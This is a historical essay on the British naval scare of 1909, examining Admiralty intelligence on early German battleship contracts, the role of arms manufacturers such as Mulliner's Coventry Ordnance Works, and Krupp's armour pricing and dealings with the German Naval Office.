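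The cost of naval expansion also fell unevenly. O'Shea writes that the programmes of 1893 and 1909 led to tax reforms that cut mainly into aristocratic wealth. Clerks and dockyard workers could therefore favour a bigger navy, assuming that aristocrats would pay for it. This support was real but cost them little, and nobody asked the crowds at launches how much they would pay themselves. The fund-raising drives that Cesario mentions are better evidence of willingness to pay, because donors spent their own money.

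### What readers believed

Stead believed in what he called "Government by Newspaper", in which editors represented the people better than politicians did. Ministers partly accepted this. In December 1884 Childers warned Gladstone that opinion in the Liberal newspapers, in London and the provinces, seemed to be that the new programme was much too small, and politicians generally considered the provincial press a better guide to national opinion than the London press. Yet Hamilton noted that very few members had bothered to attend the Commons debate on the programme. If ministers believed that the papers reflected voters' opinions, the papers could affect policy even when voters were thinking about something else.

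Surviving newspapers are good evidence of what officers wanted the public to hear and what ministers were reading when they made decisions, but much weaker evidence of what ordinary readers thought. Editors chose which letters to print, and circulation figures show only how many copies were sold. Some buyers may never have read the naval column, and those who did may have already agreed with it or thought it was nonsense. Diaries and police reports are closer to what people thought, but few people kept diaries, and undercover policemen were mainly listening for trouble.

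## The British naval scare of 1909: what the intelligence files show

Britain ordered two capital ships in its 1908 programme and eight in its 1909 programme. In the months between, the Admiralty received secret reports that Germany had placed orders for some of its own 1909 ships ahead of schedule. David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, called the reports "contractors' gossip", and many historians have doubted them since. Critics of the arms trade blamed the alarm on firms that were short of work. In *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, however, Seligmann argues from the Admiralty's files that intelligence about Germany started the crisis, drove it and largely decided how it ended.

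### From two ships to eight

On 13 October 1908 the *Berliner Tageblatt* reported that German yards already had orders for two battleships that the Naval Office was not due to order until after 1 April 1909. Captain Herbert Heath, the new British naval attaché in Berlin, promptly confirmed the story. British admirals reasoned that the ships would therefore be finished early. Under the published timetable Germany would have at most 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, but the Admiralty now forecast 17 and thought 21 possible.

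On 15 January 1909 the Sea Lords, the admirals on the Admiralty's governing board, signed a statement that the German acceleration was real. They let it be known that they would resign together if the government ignored them. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the Admiralty, asked for six capital ships and then for eight. Lloyd George and Winston Churchill thought four were enough. After months of argument the Cabinet agreed to build four ships and, if necessary, another four, which appeared only in a footnote to the estimates.

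McKenna presented the estimates to the Commons on 16 March. According to a New Zealand newspaper report in the Papers Past archive, he warned that Germany would complete 13 dreadnoughts in 1911 instead of nine, and perhaps four more by April 1912. He also admitted that the government no longer knew how fast Germany was building, and an opponent quoted his words back to him a year later (Hansard, 1910). Herbert Asquith, the prime minister, said that Germany had placed orders and collected materials early for four ships of its next programme, and had perhaps laid down one or two of them. *The Spectator* (1909) found the government's forecasts "so confused and so tentative" that it refused to go into them.

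The Unionists demanded all eight ships at once, with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, a page on Arming All Sides, a website that campaigns against the arms trade, credits the slogan to the MP George Wyndham. Fisher was also privately passing information to J. L. Garvin, the editor of the *Observer*, who campaigned for the larger programme.

On 29 March Arthur Lee moved a vote of censure for the Unionists. He calculated that even with all eight ships Britain might have only 20 dreadnoughts to Germany's 17 in April 1912. He also denied that his party had created a panic, and said that if anyone had manufactured one it was Asquith, with his warning of 16 March (Hansard, *Vote of Censure*). Lee had a party reason for saying so, but the timing partly supports him, because the Berlin newspaper story had been in print for five months without causing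 comparable alarm in Britain. The House rejected his motion by 353 votes to 134, according to the *Auckland Star*'s *Britain's Need* (1909).

### Croydon votes

On the day of the censure debate, voters in Croydon, south of London, elected a new MP to replace Hugh Arnold-Forster, who had died. Arnold-Forster had taken the navy's case to Stead in 1884. The Unionist, Sir Robert Hermon-Hodge, won with 11,989 votes against 8,041 for the Liberal and 886 for Labour. A cable in the *Colonist*'s *The Croydon Election* (1909) reported that the parties had fought the election over dreadnoughts and that the result caused a sensation when it reached the Commons during Balfour's speech.

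The winner at Croydon told his supporters that the voters had backed a strong navy and tariff reform, meaning new import duties, but that he would have won easily on tariff reform alone. He had an interest in promoting tariff reform, while the *Spectator*, which printed his remark, favoured free trade and preferred to credit "A strong Navy and no Socialism". The seat was already Unionist, and the most striking change since 1906 was that Labour lost 3,121 of its 4,007 votes. The result may have worried Liberal MPs with small majorities, but it is weak evidence that voters wanted eight ships.

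On 26 July McKenna announced that the government would build the second four ships and have them ready by March 1912. The reason he gave had changed since March. In Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy* he first cites Italy and Austria, which had each begun a programme of four dreadnoughts, and then says that Germany had laid down 11 large ships in three years against Britain's eight. The German total must include the Blücher and one ship begun early. Lee complained that McKenna no longer said how far the fears about Germany had come true. Under the two-power standard the Italian and Austrian ships were a good reason to build, but the public had been frightened by Germany.

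### The case against Mulliner

Herbert Hall Mulliner was a carriage manufacturer's son who had made measuring instruments and then gun parts. In 1905 he became managing director of the Coventry Ordnance Works, according to the Grace's Guide entry *Herbert Hall Mulliner*. John Brown owned half of the firm, and Cammell Laird and Fairfield owned a quarter each. Only Armstrong and Vickers supplied the heaviest naval guns and gun mountings, the machinery that carries and aims a gun, and the three owners wanted a share of that market.

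The owners planned a works that could arm one complete battleship a year, but Lloyd-Jones and Lewis found in its board papers that the Admiralty ordered no heavy mountings from it until 1909. The firm lost £54,600 in 1908. In January 1909 its directors complained that the lack of British orders put off foreign buyers and had prevented a large Italian contract. Other firms had idle plant too. Lee told the Commons that the armour makers had expanded at the government's request until they could produce 45,000 tons a year, and had then received orders for only 550 tons in 1907 and 13,915 tons in 1908.

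In May 1906 Mulliner told the Admiralty, through a general at the War Office, that Krupp was greatly enlarging its works at Essen and that the new machinery could only be meant for more heavy guns and mountings. He wrote again in July 1908. On 3 March 1909, according to Arming All Sides, he repeated his warnings to ministers at 10 Downing Street, and about ten days later the government published naval estimates £2,823,200 higher than the previous year's. His firm received its first order for heavy mountings that August. This sequence makes it look as if Mulliner had frightened the government into buying his firm's products.

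Arming All Sides gets some details wrong. It states that in February 1909 Mulliner briefed Sir Charles Ottley, whom it identifies as director of naval intelligence and a former Armstrong employee. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis show that Ottley had left the intelligence post in 1908 and did not join Armstrong until 1913. Arming All Sides also calls Balfour a shareholder in the Coventry works, although three companies held all the shares. These mistakes make the people around Mulliner look more closely connected than they were.

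The order of events is the more serious problem. Mulliner went to Downing Street nearly seven weeks after the Sea Lords signed their statement, and more than four months after Heath confirmed the early contracts. The meeting may have helped persuade Asquith, but the admirals had already made up their minds.

In April 1909 McKenna told Parliament that the Admiralty had so far bought 12-inch mountings only from Vickers and from Armstrong's works at Elswick. He said these two could meet the current year's needs, and he proposed to give Coventry a trial order (Hansard, 1909). By 14 July Coventry had a trial order for guns but none for mountings, and Hansard records an MP's complaint that much of its plant was idle. McKenna told the Commons in October that the Admiralty had placed a conditional order for mountings on 20 August. The order came less than four weeks after he had confirmed the second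 four ships. With eight ships to arm, the Admiralty had a practical reason to use a third supplier.

The firm's order book grew quickly after that, and the value of its naval ordnance work rose from £428,413 in January 1910 to £1,117,333 in January 1912. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis give much smaller figures for 1907 and 1908, but these don't seem to measure the same thing, so they aren't a reliable guide to the size of the increase in 1909.

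Mulliner had lost his post by the time the order came. In August 1909 he began writing to *The Times* to complain that the government had neglected his warnings for three years, which is hard to square with the claim that he had manufactured a successful scare. The *Spectator* (1910) reported that McKenna called the charges absurd and said the Coventry works had been excellent contractors throughout. The Unionists used Mulliner's story against the government in the January 1910 election, and a Royal Commission on the arms trade examined it again in 1935. Much of his fame comes from this publicity, which he started after the Cabinet had made its decision.

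### What the Admiralty knew without him

The Admiralty saw at once that Mulliner had something to sell. Captain Henry Jackson, the Controller of the Navy, wrote on the 1906 letter that "a confirmation of this intelligence from an unprejudiced source is desirable". The Admiralty also knew already that Krupp was expanding its works at Essen. Rear-Admiral John Jellicoe later noted that the department had known of the extensions in 1905. Krupp spent more than 28 million marks on Essen between 1903 and 1908, and the works grew by about five acres a year. The firm could hardly hide this growth, and it often let foreign officers look round.

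Britain had no secret service until the end of 1909, and the navy had only £500 a year for secret work, so its best source was the naval attaché, who read the German press and toured the yards. Commander Philip Dumas, attaché from 1906 to 1908, visited Essen in September 1906 and saw new construction everywhere. When he returned in August 1907, Krupp was building two workshops of 22,000 square metres each for German government orders alone.

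These workshops mattered because a dreadnought's guns and mountings took longer to make than its hull. Dumas had already reported that German yards working at full capacity could build nine battleships and three large cruisers in two years and nine months. The Admiralty did not worry much about this while Krupp could not arm so many ships at once, but Krupp's expansion removed that limit.

Seligmann uses the second letter, of July 1908, to show how little Mulliner added. Edmond Slade, the Director of Naval Intelligence, wrote in a minute that it merely confirmed reports his department had been receiving from time to time. In the same document, though, he estimated that Germany could double its output and lay down eight or nine battleships a year. A recent Admiralty report had put the British maximum at six. Mulliner's facts were already known and officials distrusted him, but his letter still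 had some influence because it gave Slade an occasion to write down the most alarming estimate so far.

Krupp's growth could also be explained without a secret plan. On 29 March 1909 McKenna told the Commons that the Admiralty had known about the expansion since the winter of 1907-08 (Hansard, *House Of Commons*, 1909). Krupp and the shipyards, he said, had to expand to produce what the 1908 amendment to the Navy Laws required, and he had seen no sign then that Germany meant to start any ships early.

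### Heath, Dawson and the ice at Danzig

Heath supplied most of the evidence that Germany had started early. In October 1908 he reported that the Naval Office had placed two contracts at least six months before the usual time. In November he thought there might be three early contracts. In January he reported that the Schichau yard at Danzig was collecting material for a battleship of the next programme. Schichau would not let him in, and he assumed it was hiding the ship.

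The Admiralty wanted a second source and turned to Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for Vickers. Dawson had been travelling to the Continent for the Admiralty since at least 1906. He also ran agents and passed on commercial information from Vickers. In late February 1909 he went to Germany to look at the two yards under suspicion.

At Hamburg, Blohm & Voss showed Dawson the commercial part of its yard, from which he could see the rest. He reported firmly that the firm had laid down no warships beyond those the Admiralty knew about. But it was hurrying one ship, perhaps to clear the slip, and seemed to be assembling material for another. At Danzig, the Schichau yard refused to admit him, so he walked out on the rough ice in front of it. He saw that a small cruiser had left its slip earlier than he expected and that workmen had begun the keel of a large battleship in its place.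 Schichau was not due to receive the contract for that ship until 1 April.

Other reports suggested the same thing, but some informants had interests of their own. In December 1908 a representative of Erhardt, a German arms firm that competed with Krupp, told the British military attaché in Constantinople that Krupp was secretly preparing to match the whole British fleet. Members of an Argentine commission that was looking to buy warships said they had seen about a hundred large naval guns nearing completion at Essen. They also reported seeing a battleship that was four months into construction a month before it was officially ordered.

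Seligmann thinks the Admiralty trusted Dawson, but not Mulliner, because Dawson had a naval background. But Dawson's firm, Vickers, had at least as much to gain from a larger programme as Coventry did. McKenna told Parliament that the Admiralty had been in contact with Vickers and Armstrong about extending their gun-mounting plant, and that both firms ordered the work in February. According to Hansard's *Supply of Gun Mountings*, he accepted that a contractor extends its plant knowing that orders will follow. Vickers therefore began to enlarge its works in expectation of the danger in the same month that Dawson left for Germany to find out whether it was real.

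Dawson's reports still look fairly honest. If he had only wanted to frighten the Admiralty, he would not have said that Hamburg had laid down no extra ships. Heath, who had nothing to sell, had also reported before him, and the German government soon confirmed the most important part of what both men had reported.

### Early contracts and late ships

At the end of March 1909 Tirpitz told the Reichstag that in the autumn of 1908 the Naval Office had promised Schichau the contract for the battleship that became the Oldenburg, and Blohm & Voss the contract for the battle cruiser Goeben. He said he had done it to get a better price. The yards would receive no money before the Reichstag voted it, and he expected delivery 36 months after 1 April 1909. The British reports of early orders, which Lloyd George had called gossip, were therefore true.

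Asquith told the Commons that Germany had brought forward four ships. Tirpitz admitted to promising two. The Admiralty's intelligence digest for April 1909 also counted two, and in July McKenna claimed only that Germany had laid down one ship early. The British figure fell from four to one in about four months, but the demand for four extra ships did not change.

The forecasts for 1912 also depended on how quickly German yards could build. The German programmes from 1906-07 to 1909-10 contained 13 dreadnoughts, the number the Admiralty had expected before the scare. The next two programmes contained four each. A forecast of 17 therefore meant that Germany would finish the 1910-11 ships by April 1912. If it ordered them six months early, in October 1909, the yards would have 30 months to build them. A forecast of 21 meant that it would also order the 1911-12 ships about a year and a half early.

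Slade thought that Germany could complete a ship in little more than two years. That was not obviously unreasonable, since the Royal Navy had commissioned HMS Dreadnought 17 months after the first order for her materials, though it had ordered her gun mountings about six months before that. But German yards took 36 to 40 months to complete large ships, so a ship ordered in October 1909 could not be ready before October 1912. Even the old figure of 13 was too high for the spring of 1912, because the 1909-10 ships would only then be starting to enter service.

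The Naval Office's official completion date for both the Oldenburg and the Goeben was 8 April 1912 (Hansard, *House Of Commons*, 1910), and neither ship entered service early. Germany had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912 by Seligmann's count. *Arming All Sides* gives nine, perhaps because it stops counting a few weeks sooner. In August 1909 an MP asked whether ministers still believed the German government's assurance that it would not have 13 before the end of 1912 (Hansard, *House Of Commons*, 1909). That assurance was far closer to the truth than the Admiralty's forecast.

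Seligmann thinks the admirals went wrong because of the kind of evidence they had. An attaché on a tour could see slips, cranes and workshops, but not the Naval Office changing a design halfway through or an inspector arriving late. He also could not easily see that Krupp and Dillingen regularly delivered armour plate behind schedule. Krupp, whose size had frightened the Admiralty, was one of the reasons German ships took so long. By December 1913 the Sea Lords were telling Churchill that a German dreadnought took 36 months to build and a British one 27.

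By Lee's figures, the first four ships alone would have given Britain 16 dreadnoughts in April 1912, against the ten that Germany actually had. That is a margin of 60 per cent, which the Admiralty adopted as its standard during McKenna's time there. Britain did not need the second four to be safe in 1912. They were more useful later, since Germany kept starting four ships a year until 1911-12, but the government could have ordered them a year later and still had them in time.

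### Did the admirals believe their own forecast?

Some historians suspect that the Admiralty used the German threat to get a larger budget. The best evidence against this is a private letter of 19 January 1909 from Sir Alfred Winsloe, the Fourth Sea Lord, to a former colleague. Winsloe wrote that Germany would have 17 dreadnoughts by April 1912 and could have 21, and he had no reason to exaggerate to a fellow officer. An internal Admiralty publication still recorded the early German contracts as fact in January 1913. This is weaker evidence because the contracts were real, so recording them doesn't show that the Admiralty had believed the forecast of 17 ships.

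Fisher is harder to judge, since he said whatever suited him at the time, so Seligmann looks at what he did instead. Fisher had accepted cuts for several years and had been reluctant to fight over the 1908 estimates, but in 1909 he fought for six and then eight ships and lost his support in the Cabinet by doing so. This suggests he was worried, although he may also have sensed that he could win.

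McKenna had come from the Treasury with a reputation for cutting spending, and Seligmann argues that only a real belief in the intelligence could have changed his mind. The dates only partly support this. Seligmann's evidence includes a letter of 5 May 1908 in which Fisher boasts that McKenna had agreed "to eat every word" he had said at the Treasury. The first rumours of early German orders came almost three months later. By the time Fisher wrote, Germany had published a law to build four large ships a year, and this was apparently why McKenna accepted a bigger programme for 1909. The secret reports can explain only why he later asked for even more.

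The junior Sea Lords had also wanted more ships before they had any such reports, and in December 1907 they had pressed Fisher to resist cuts. Because they already thought the programme too small, they would have found it easy to believe the worst about Germany without being dishonest. Tirpitz made this easier still by always denying that he ordered ships in advance. When the Admiralty found that he had, it stopped believing what he said about completion dates. Fisher told a royal secretary that Britain needed "a large margin against lying".

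### Slack yards in both countries

Dumas had offered a simpler reason for the early orders. In the first week of August 1908, just back from Berlin, he told the Admiralty that Germany was starting the ships early to give its yards work during a severe trade depression. He wrote his accounts of this in March 1909 and later, when he knew how things had turned out. But on 14 August 1908 Fisher wrote to McKenna about a report that the Germans would lay down an extra dreadnought "to take advantage of slackness of work in German dockyards". Fisher must have got this from someone like Dumas, and he passed it on months before the alarm began.

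Tirpitz gave a similar explanation in the Reichstag. A yard that needs work will accept a lower price, and he said that Schichau had started early to keep men it would otherwise have had to dismiss. Tirpitz had an obvious motive to make the affair sound harmless, but Dumas, who had no such motive, had said much the same eight months earlier.

In July 1909 McKenna told the Commons that the only possible explanation for the early start was that Germany wanted the ship as soon as possible. He had known of another explanation since Fisher's letter of August 1908, though he may have come to think it wrong or forgotten it. That explanation would have weakened the case for eight ships.

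The British government also used naval work to relieve unemployment that winter, and few people in Britain would have called this preparation for war. McKenna told the House in March that Portsmouth dockyard was discharging 1,226 temporary men. It had taken on 940 of them after Asquith promised in October 1908 to help the unemployed.

If Dumas was right, the scare began with a German domestic interest. Shipyards in Danzig and Hamburg needed work, and the Naval Office helped them in a way that also saved it money. The Admiralty in London then saw a real change in German behaviour and chose the most threatening explanation for it. Accounts that consider only British arms firms or only the size of the German fleet leave this out.

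### Who gained

The navy gained the most, getting four more capital ships than the Cabinet's economisers had wanted to order. Vickers and Armstrong also did very well. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis report that net profits trebled at Vickers and doubled at Armstrong between 1908 and 1913, though the 1909 programme was only one of several reasons. The government had to find the money in the 1909 budget, and the Unionists, who had demanded the ships, opposed the taxes.

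The Coventry works gained orders but still lost £89,200 in 1909, £59,900 in 1910 and £187,200 in 1911. By late 1910 its machines were almost fully occupied with government work, and Lloyd-Jones and Lewis blame the losses on inefficient production. Its bankers cut its overdraft and its three owners had to lend it more money, so if the owners had planned the scare, it was a poor investment.

Coventry's connections helped it more once the programme existed. In November 1909 Charles Ellis, who sat on its board for John Brown, complained that the Admiralty had been holding drawings for 12-inch mountings without approving them. He was counting on Reginald Bacon, the former head of naval ordnance who had replaced Mulliner, to take the matter up in person. Within a month the Admiralty had approved several drawings. By the summer of 1910 Coventry was competing with both older gun makers, as McKenna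 assured Lee (Hansard, *Naval Armaments*). Lee had asked because he had heard that Vickers and Armstrong were acting together and that the country had therefore been paying for guns without real competition.

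## Company records: Krupp, Vickers, armour prices and profits

In 1910 Arthur Lee only suspected that Britain's two big gun makers were acting together, but Germany's armour makers did so more or less openly. Krupp of Essen and the Dillinger Hüttenwerke, a steelworks at Dillingen in the Saar, supplied almost all the fleet's thick armour plate and charged the same price for it. Krupp also made all the battleships' heavy guns. Krupp's dealings with the navy are unusually well documented because Weir could use both the Naval Office's files and the firm's own archive.

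### From one armour maker to two, and back to one

Before 1876 the German navy bought what little armour it needed in Britain. Dillingen was then its main supplier until 1890, when the navy invited Krupp into the business. In 1893 the two firms formed an alliance instead of competing. A year later Krupp perfected a nickel-steel plate far stronger than anything the navy had used before, and in 1898 it secured an extension of its German patent, which helped to keep other firms out.

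The new plate cost about 2,320 marks a ton in 1899, against roughly 1,500 for the older kind, but it cut the weight of armour a ship needed by almost half. Weir's figures suggest that the navy saved money, although he doubts it because Krupp charged so much. Two tons of old plate cost about 3,000 marks, and one ton of the new plate gave nearly the same protection for almost a quarter less. Designers could also use the spare weight for other things. Krupp may still have charged far more than the plate cost to make.

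The Naval Office complained mainly that foreign buyers paid less for armour. In 1899 its Weapons Division found that Krupp had offered the United States Navy the same armour for 2,192 marks a ton, 128 marks below the German price. Sudden price increases were also a problem, and by January 1897 they had raised the armour bill for one light cruiser from 500,000 marks to about 663,000.

### The quarrel of 1900

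In February 1900, with the second Navy Law before the Reichstag, liberal newspapers accused Krupp and Dillingen of making 176 million marks in profit on armour for the state. Weir believes that most of these stories came from the News Office, Tirpitz's publicity section. If so, Tirpitz was using it against the firm he most depended on to build the fleet. He also told the Reichstag's budget committee that new competition was overdue.

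Friedrich Alfred Krupp replied that he owned the firm and could charge what he liked. He hinted that he would close the armour works, which was probably a bluff. In May he met the Kaiser at Wiesbaden and threatened to turn the armour business into a separate joint-stock company. The Kaiser then urged Tirpitz to calm things down.

The newspapers returned to the subject in March 1901. The *Freisinnige Zeitung* calculated that Krupp charged the German navy 400 marks a ton more than the American one, which would cost taxpayers 60 million marks over the whole programme. Krupp put the gap at 222 marks and blamed it on the Naval Office's strict inspections and its habit of ordering armour ship by ship, while the Americans ordered for a whole class at once. Tirpitz passed this explanation on to the budget committee, as the firm had asked, but the price still fell that year.

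| Date | Marks per ton | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 2,320 | Krupp and Dillingen have no German rival |
| 1901 | 1,900 | After the press campaign and questions in the Reichstag |
| 1905 | 1,780 | The American firm Midvale is selling in Europe |
| Late 1906 | 1,750 | The Naval Office is talking to Thyssen and Midvale |
| May 1907 | 1,680 | Talks with Thyssen continue |
| June 1907 | 1,630 | Thyssen hesitates over the risk |
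| August 1907 | 1,600 | Krupp and Dillingen want a contract to 1915 |
| Early 1909 | 1,550 | The long-term price until the war |

*Price of Krupp and Dillingen armour for the German navy, from Weir.*

The price fell by 770 marks, or a third, in ten years. Weir attributes the later cuts mainly to American competition, and for 1905 he is probably right. Midvale had offered armour at 1,650 marks in 1903 and was breaking into the Italian market. Admiral von Eickstedt, who ran the Naval Office's Construction Department, admitted in 1907 that "the Krupp Firm will do everything in its own interest".

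But more than half of the total fall came in 1901, before Midvale's cheap offer. Public embarrassment seems to have lowered the price more than foreign competition did that year, although Krupp may also have expected other firms to master the process soon. The most obvious reason Krupp and Dillingen kept cutting their price in 1907 is that Tirpitz was negotiating with another German steelmaker. American competition does not explain these cuts very well. Midvale's price had dropped to 1,450 marks during a price war in 1906, but American armour was back at 1,750 by the end of that year.

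### The competitor that never started

That steelmaker was Thyssen of Mülheim. The first talks failed in June 1907 because the firm was unsure about competing with both Krupp and Midvale. They resumed in 1909 at the request of Count Oppersdorff, a Reichstag member who wanted to break the monopoly. In January 1910 Thyssen asked for at least a third of all the navy's armour orders for ten years. It offered a low price until 1915, after which it could charge whatever Krupp and Dillingen charged.

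Three of Tirpitz's department heads advised against guaranteeing orders to a competitor of Krupp and Dillingen. The two firms had already cut their price to 1,550 marks, could deliver at once and promised to hold the price, and the competitor might join them after five years anyway. The navy signed a long-term agreement with Krupp and Dillingen, which lasted until the war.

Oppersdorff had also suggested a state armour works. According to Epkenhans's *Grundprobleme des Verhältnisses von Staat, Militär und Rüstungsindustrie in Deutschland, 1871–1933*, a survey of how the German state and military dealt with arms makers, officials in 1913 estimated the cost at 35 million marks. A state factory for naval guns would have cost 100 million. The first German dreadnoughts cost between 37 and 47 million marks each, so an armour works would have cost roughly as much as one battleship. However, Eickstedt's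 successor thought a state works might need ten years to compete with Krupp. Tirpitz would not cut shipbuilding even to hire enough inspectors, so he was unlikely to give up a battleship to pay for a factory.

The Naval Office bargained well, using the threat of a competitor to get a price low enough that it no longer needed one. Krupp also did reasonably well, giving up some profit on each ton in return for years of guaranteed orders.

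### Inspectors, lists and state yards

The Naval Office had far more power over its other suppliers. A firm could work on a German warship only if it was on the Suppliers List, and it had to qualify separately for each kind of product. To be listed, it had to let officials inspect its works, workforce and finances, and it had to send samples for testing at its own expense. If its products fell below standard, the Naval Office removed it from the list until it qualified again.

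A naval inspector was stationed in every yard building for the fleet, and private yards had to send their letters to Berlin through him so that he could add comments. Yards also needed approval for any work beyond the contract. They could make no more than 15 per cent profit on this extra work, which left them little reason to invent alterations.

The navy could be hard on its contractors. Bruno Koch, a builder who worked on the expansion of the state yard at Danzig, ran about 5 per cent over the contract price, and the Naval Office refused to pay the excess. Koch sued, complaining that he was fighting a system and not a person. His firm went bankrupt before 1914, and the case dragged on until 1921.

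The navy could also get good terms without a dispute where several firms could make the same thing. In 1900 Siemens and Halske offered a 10 per cent rebate on electrical equipment in return for more orders. Krupp's rebate on naval orders in 1903 was 2.5 per cent.

The three state yards, at Kiel, Wilhelmshaven and Danzig, were supposed to build some ships so that the navy could judge what a ship ought to cost. Weir describes Wilhelmshaven as the cheapest yard for the ships of 1905 to 1908, but Epkenhans concludes that the state yards' operating and production costs were higher than the private yards'. The two may be measuring different things, since a state yard did not need to earn a profit and could report a low price for a ship that was expensive to build. Naval officials were already complaining in 1904 that it was getting harder to keep the state yards' prices below the private ones.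 The comparison covered only hulls and engines. No state yard made armour or heavy guns, so the navy had no costs of its own to compare with Krupp's.

Private yards received almost two-thirds of warship orders between 1898 and 1914, up from about half before. According to Epkenhans, one reason was that Tirpitz saw the shipbuilders as political allies.

### Why Krupp's prices fell but its deliveries stayed late

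Weir concludes that the state usually prevailed over its suppliers, while Seligmann stresses that the state could not make Krupp and Dillingen deliver armour on time. Both are right, because price and delivery came up at different stages of a contract. The Naval Office settled the price before it ordered, when it could still talk to Thyssen, collect samples from Midvale or let the Reichstag complain. Once a hull was on the slip, nobody else could supply the plates quickly, and cancelling the order would have delayed the ship even more.

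Weir's own evidence supports Seligmann here. He mentions ships that were delayed in the mid-1890s because parts had not arrived, and says that late deliveries continued into the 1900s, particularly from Krupp and Dillingen. Cooperation between the two firms sometimes held up work for months. The Naval Office could have tried to set one against the other, but Dillingen was too small to supply the fleet if Krupp slowed down in retaliation.

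Weir thinks that Krupp sometimes delayed deliveries on purpose. In 1903 Krupp's directors approved a plan to take over the Vulcan shipyard at Stettin by quietly buying the yard's shares. He writes that Krupp also delivered armour and guns to Vulcan more slowly, to lower its share price and damage its standing with the navy. However, the two letters he cites are Vulcan's own and date from 1902, before the directors approved the plan. They are reasonable evidence that the deliveries caused trouble, but weak evidence of Krupp's motive.

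The inspection system could cause delays. By 1909 the Naval Office was so short of inspectors that one steelworks waited nearly three months for the tests required before delivery.

Heavy guns were a harder problem for the Naval Office than armour, because no other German firm could take over the work from Krupp. Although the Howaldt yard at Kiel built the battleship Kaiserin, the first instalment for her Krupp guns in 1911 came to more than 7.9 million marks, 17 per cent of the ship's total cost. Weir finds that the Naval Office could not force down the price of guns, so its success with armour was an exception.

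### One armour order in numbers

In 1901 the navy divided an order for 7,353 tons of armour between Krupp (3,907 tons) and Dillingen (3,446 tons). The armour was for the five battleships of the Wittelsbach class and one large cruiser. The order would have cost 16.9 million marks at 2,300 marks a ton, 14.0 million at the reduced price of 1,900, and 11.4 million at the 1909 price of 1,550.

The highest and lowest totals differ by 5.5 million marks, nearly a quarter of what a German battleship cost a few years later. This difference gives a rough idea of the profit. Krupp and Dillingen would hardly have agreed to sell at 1,550 marks a ton for years at a loss, so a ton presumably cost them no more than that in 1909. If it had cost the same in 1901, they would have made at least 750 marks on each ton sold at 2,300. Krupp's share would have been about 2.9 million marks.

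But a ton of armour may well have cost more to make in 1901. The process was newer then, and Krupp told the navy that technology, wages and overheads had all become more expensive. The estimate also leaves out what the firm had spent on developing the plate. It is therefore only a rough indication of profit, and calculating the actual figure would require Krupp's cost accounts.

Krupp's opponents made bolder estimates. In May 1912 a Social Democratic deputy named Brandes told the budget committee that Krupp had made about 28 million marks from navy contracts in 1911. The Kaiserin's guns imply a total cost of about 46 million marks per capital ship, or about 186 million for four ships a year. By Weir's account, armour and guns made up nearly a third of a ship's cost, which would be about 62 million a year, and Dillingen received part of that. A profit of 28 million would then be more than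 45 per cent of Krupp's sales of armour and guns to the German navy. Krupp also built hulls at its Germania yard and supplied smaller ships, so its profit as a share of all navy sales would be lower, but Brandes's figure still seems high.

### How much Krupp needed the navy

Krupp was less dependent on weapons than its reputation suggests. According to Epkenhans, arms made up more than 40 per cent of its sales in only a few years, and just under 40 per cent in 1914, at the height of the arms race. These figures include land and naval weapons sold at home and abroad, so the German navy's share must have been smaller. The arms workshops employed 16,300 of the firm's 82,500 workers, about one in five. Sales per worker were therefore nearly three times as high in arms as in the rest of the firm, partly because the gun shops used steel that other workers had made.

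A firm with these figures could have survived a smaller fleet, but its expensive gun and armour shops would have had few other uses. By contrast, five of the six private shipyards that built large warships by the end of the period depended mainly on merchant ships, and several of the big yards nearly collapsed in the crisis that began around 1907. Epkenhans concludes that building warships was much less lucrative than often assumed. There were probably exceptions, since a Social Democrat claimed that the Schichau yard made a profit of 800 marks per worker in 1911.

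The firm and the ministry supported each other in public when it suited them. Tirpitz was personally rather cool towards the Krupps. But in October 1913, after a deputy had exposed a bribery scandal at the firm, he wrote to Gustav Krupp that the firm and the navy "belong together historically" and that the fleet could hardly have grown as it had without Krupp. He added that attacks on the firm harmed Germany.

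Others thought the relationship had gone too far. In September 1918 Vice-Admiral Paul Behncke, who had just lost his post as head of the Naval Office, noted in his diary that people said Tirpitz had been in the hands of big industry. Tirpitz had perhaps visited Krupp, Thyssen and other magnates too often, he wrote, and "They do nothing for nothing." Behncke had reason to be angry with industrialists, who had forced him out within a day, and he was partly repeating gossip. Epkenhans (2000), in *Krupp and the Imperial German Navy, 1898-1914*, argues instead that politicians and military officials defined the arms race. The price history mostly supports him. The Naval Office had to accept Krupp's terms on guns and delivery, but their recorded disputes were about the terms of business, not how many ships Germany should build.

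### Vickers, Armstrong and the state factories

In Britain the state-owned Royal Ordnance Factories took a share of each year's gun orders, and officials offered the rest to private firms, which the government called "the trade". For the heaviest guns and their mountings, these firms were Vickers and Armstrong. In 1905 the director of contracts at the War Office reported that a new pattern of gun had come from considerable collaboration between his department and the two firms. Each firm then received orders for more than 200 guns, worth about £750,000. The guns averaged at most £3,750 each, so few can have been a battleship's heavy guns, but both the army and the navy were used to designing weapons with the two firms that would sell them.

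Lloyd-Jones and Lewis give the value of the navy's orders for guns and munitions, in millions of pounds.

| Year | State factories | Private firms | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901-02 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 54.1% |
| 1907-08 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 40.0% |
| 1909-10 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 40.9% |
| 1911-12 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 63.8% |
| 1913-14 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 77.6% |

The private share almost doubled in four years because private firms took £4.3 million of the £4.5 million increase in orders, while the state factories' orders barely changed. The government had also relied on private firms for extra army orders during the South African War, when the private share rose from 65 to 82 per cent in a year, before falling to 45 per cent by 1908-09. In both cases the state kept its own factories fairly steadily employed and used private firms to meet the peaks. The rising share after 1909 was therefore probably a result of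 the bigger naval programme, and not a sign that the firms' growing influence had caused it.

This arrangement gave the firms the interest in further orders that McNeill described. Sir Robert Hadfield, whose Sheffield company made shells, told his shareholders in 1915 that the government had treated private contractors "shabbily" after the South African War. He therefore thought it unfair to blame them for shortages in 1914.

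### The patent pool and other ties

The British armour market was less competitive than the number of suppliers suggests. In 1900 the armour makers Vickers, John Brown and Cammell set up the Harvey United Steel Company to manage the British rights to two processes for hardening armour, Krupp's and one named after the American inventor Harvey. In such a patent pool, rivals put their rights into one company and all use them on agreed terms. This avoids patent disputes between them, but an outsider who wants to make modern armour has to deal with the firms already making it.

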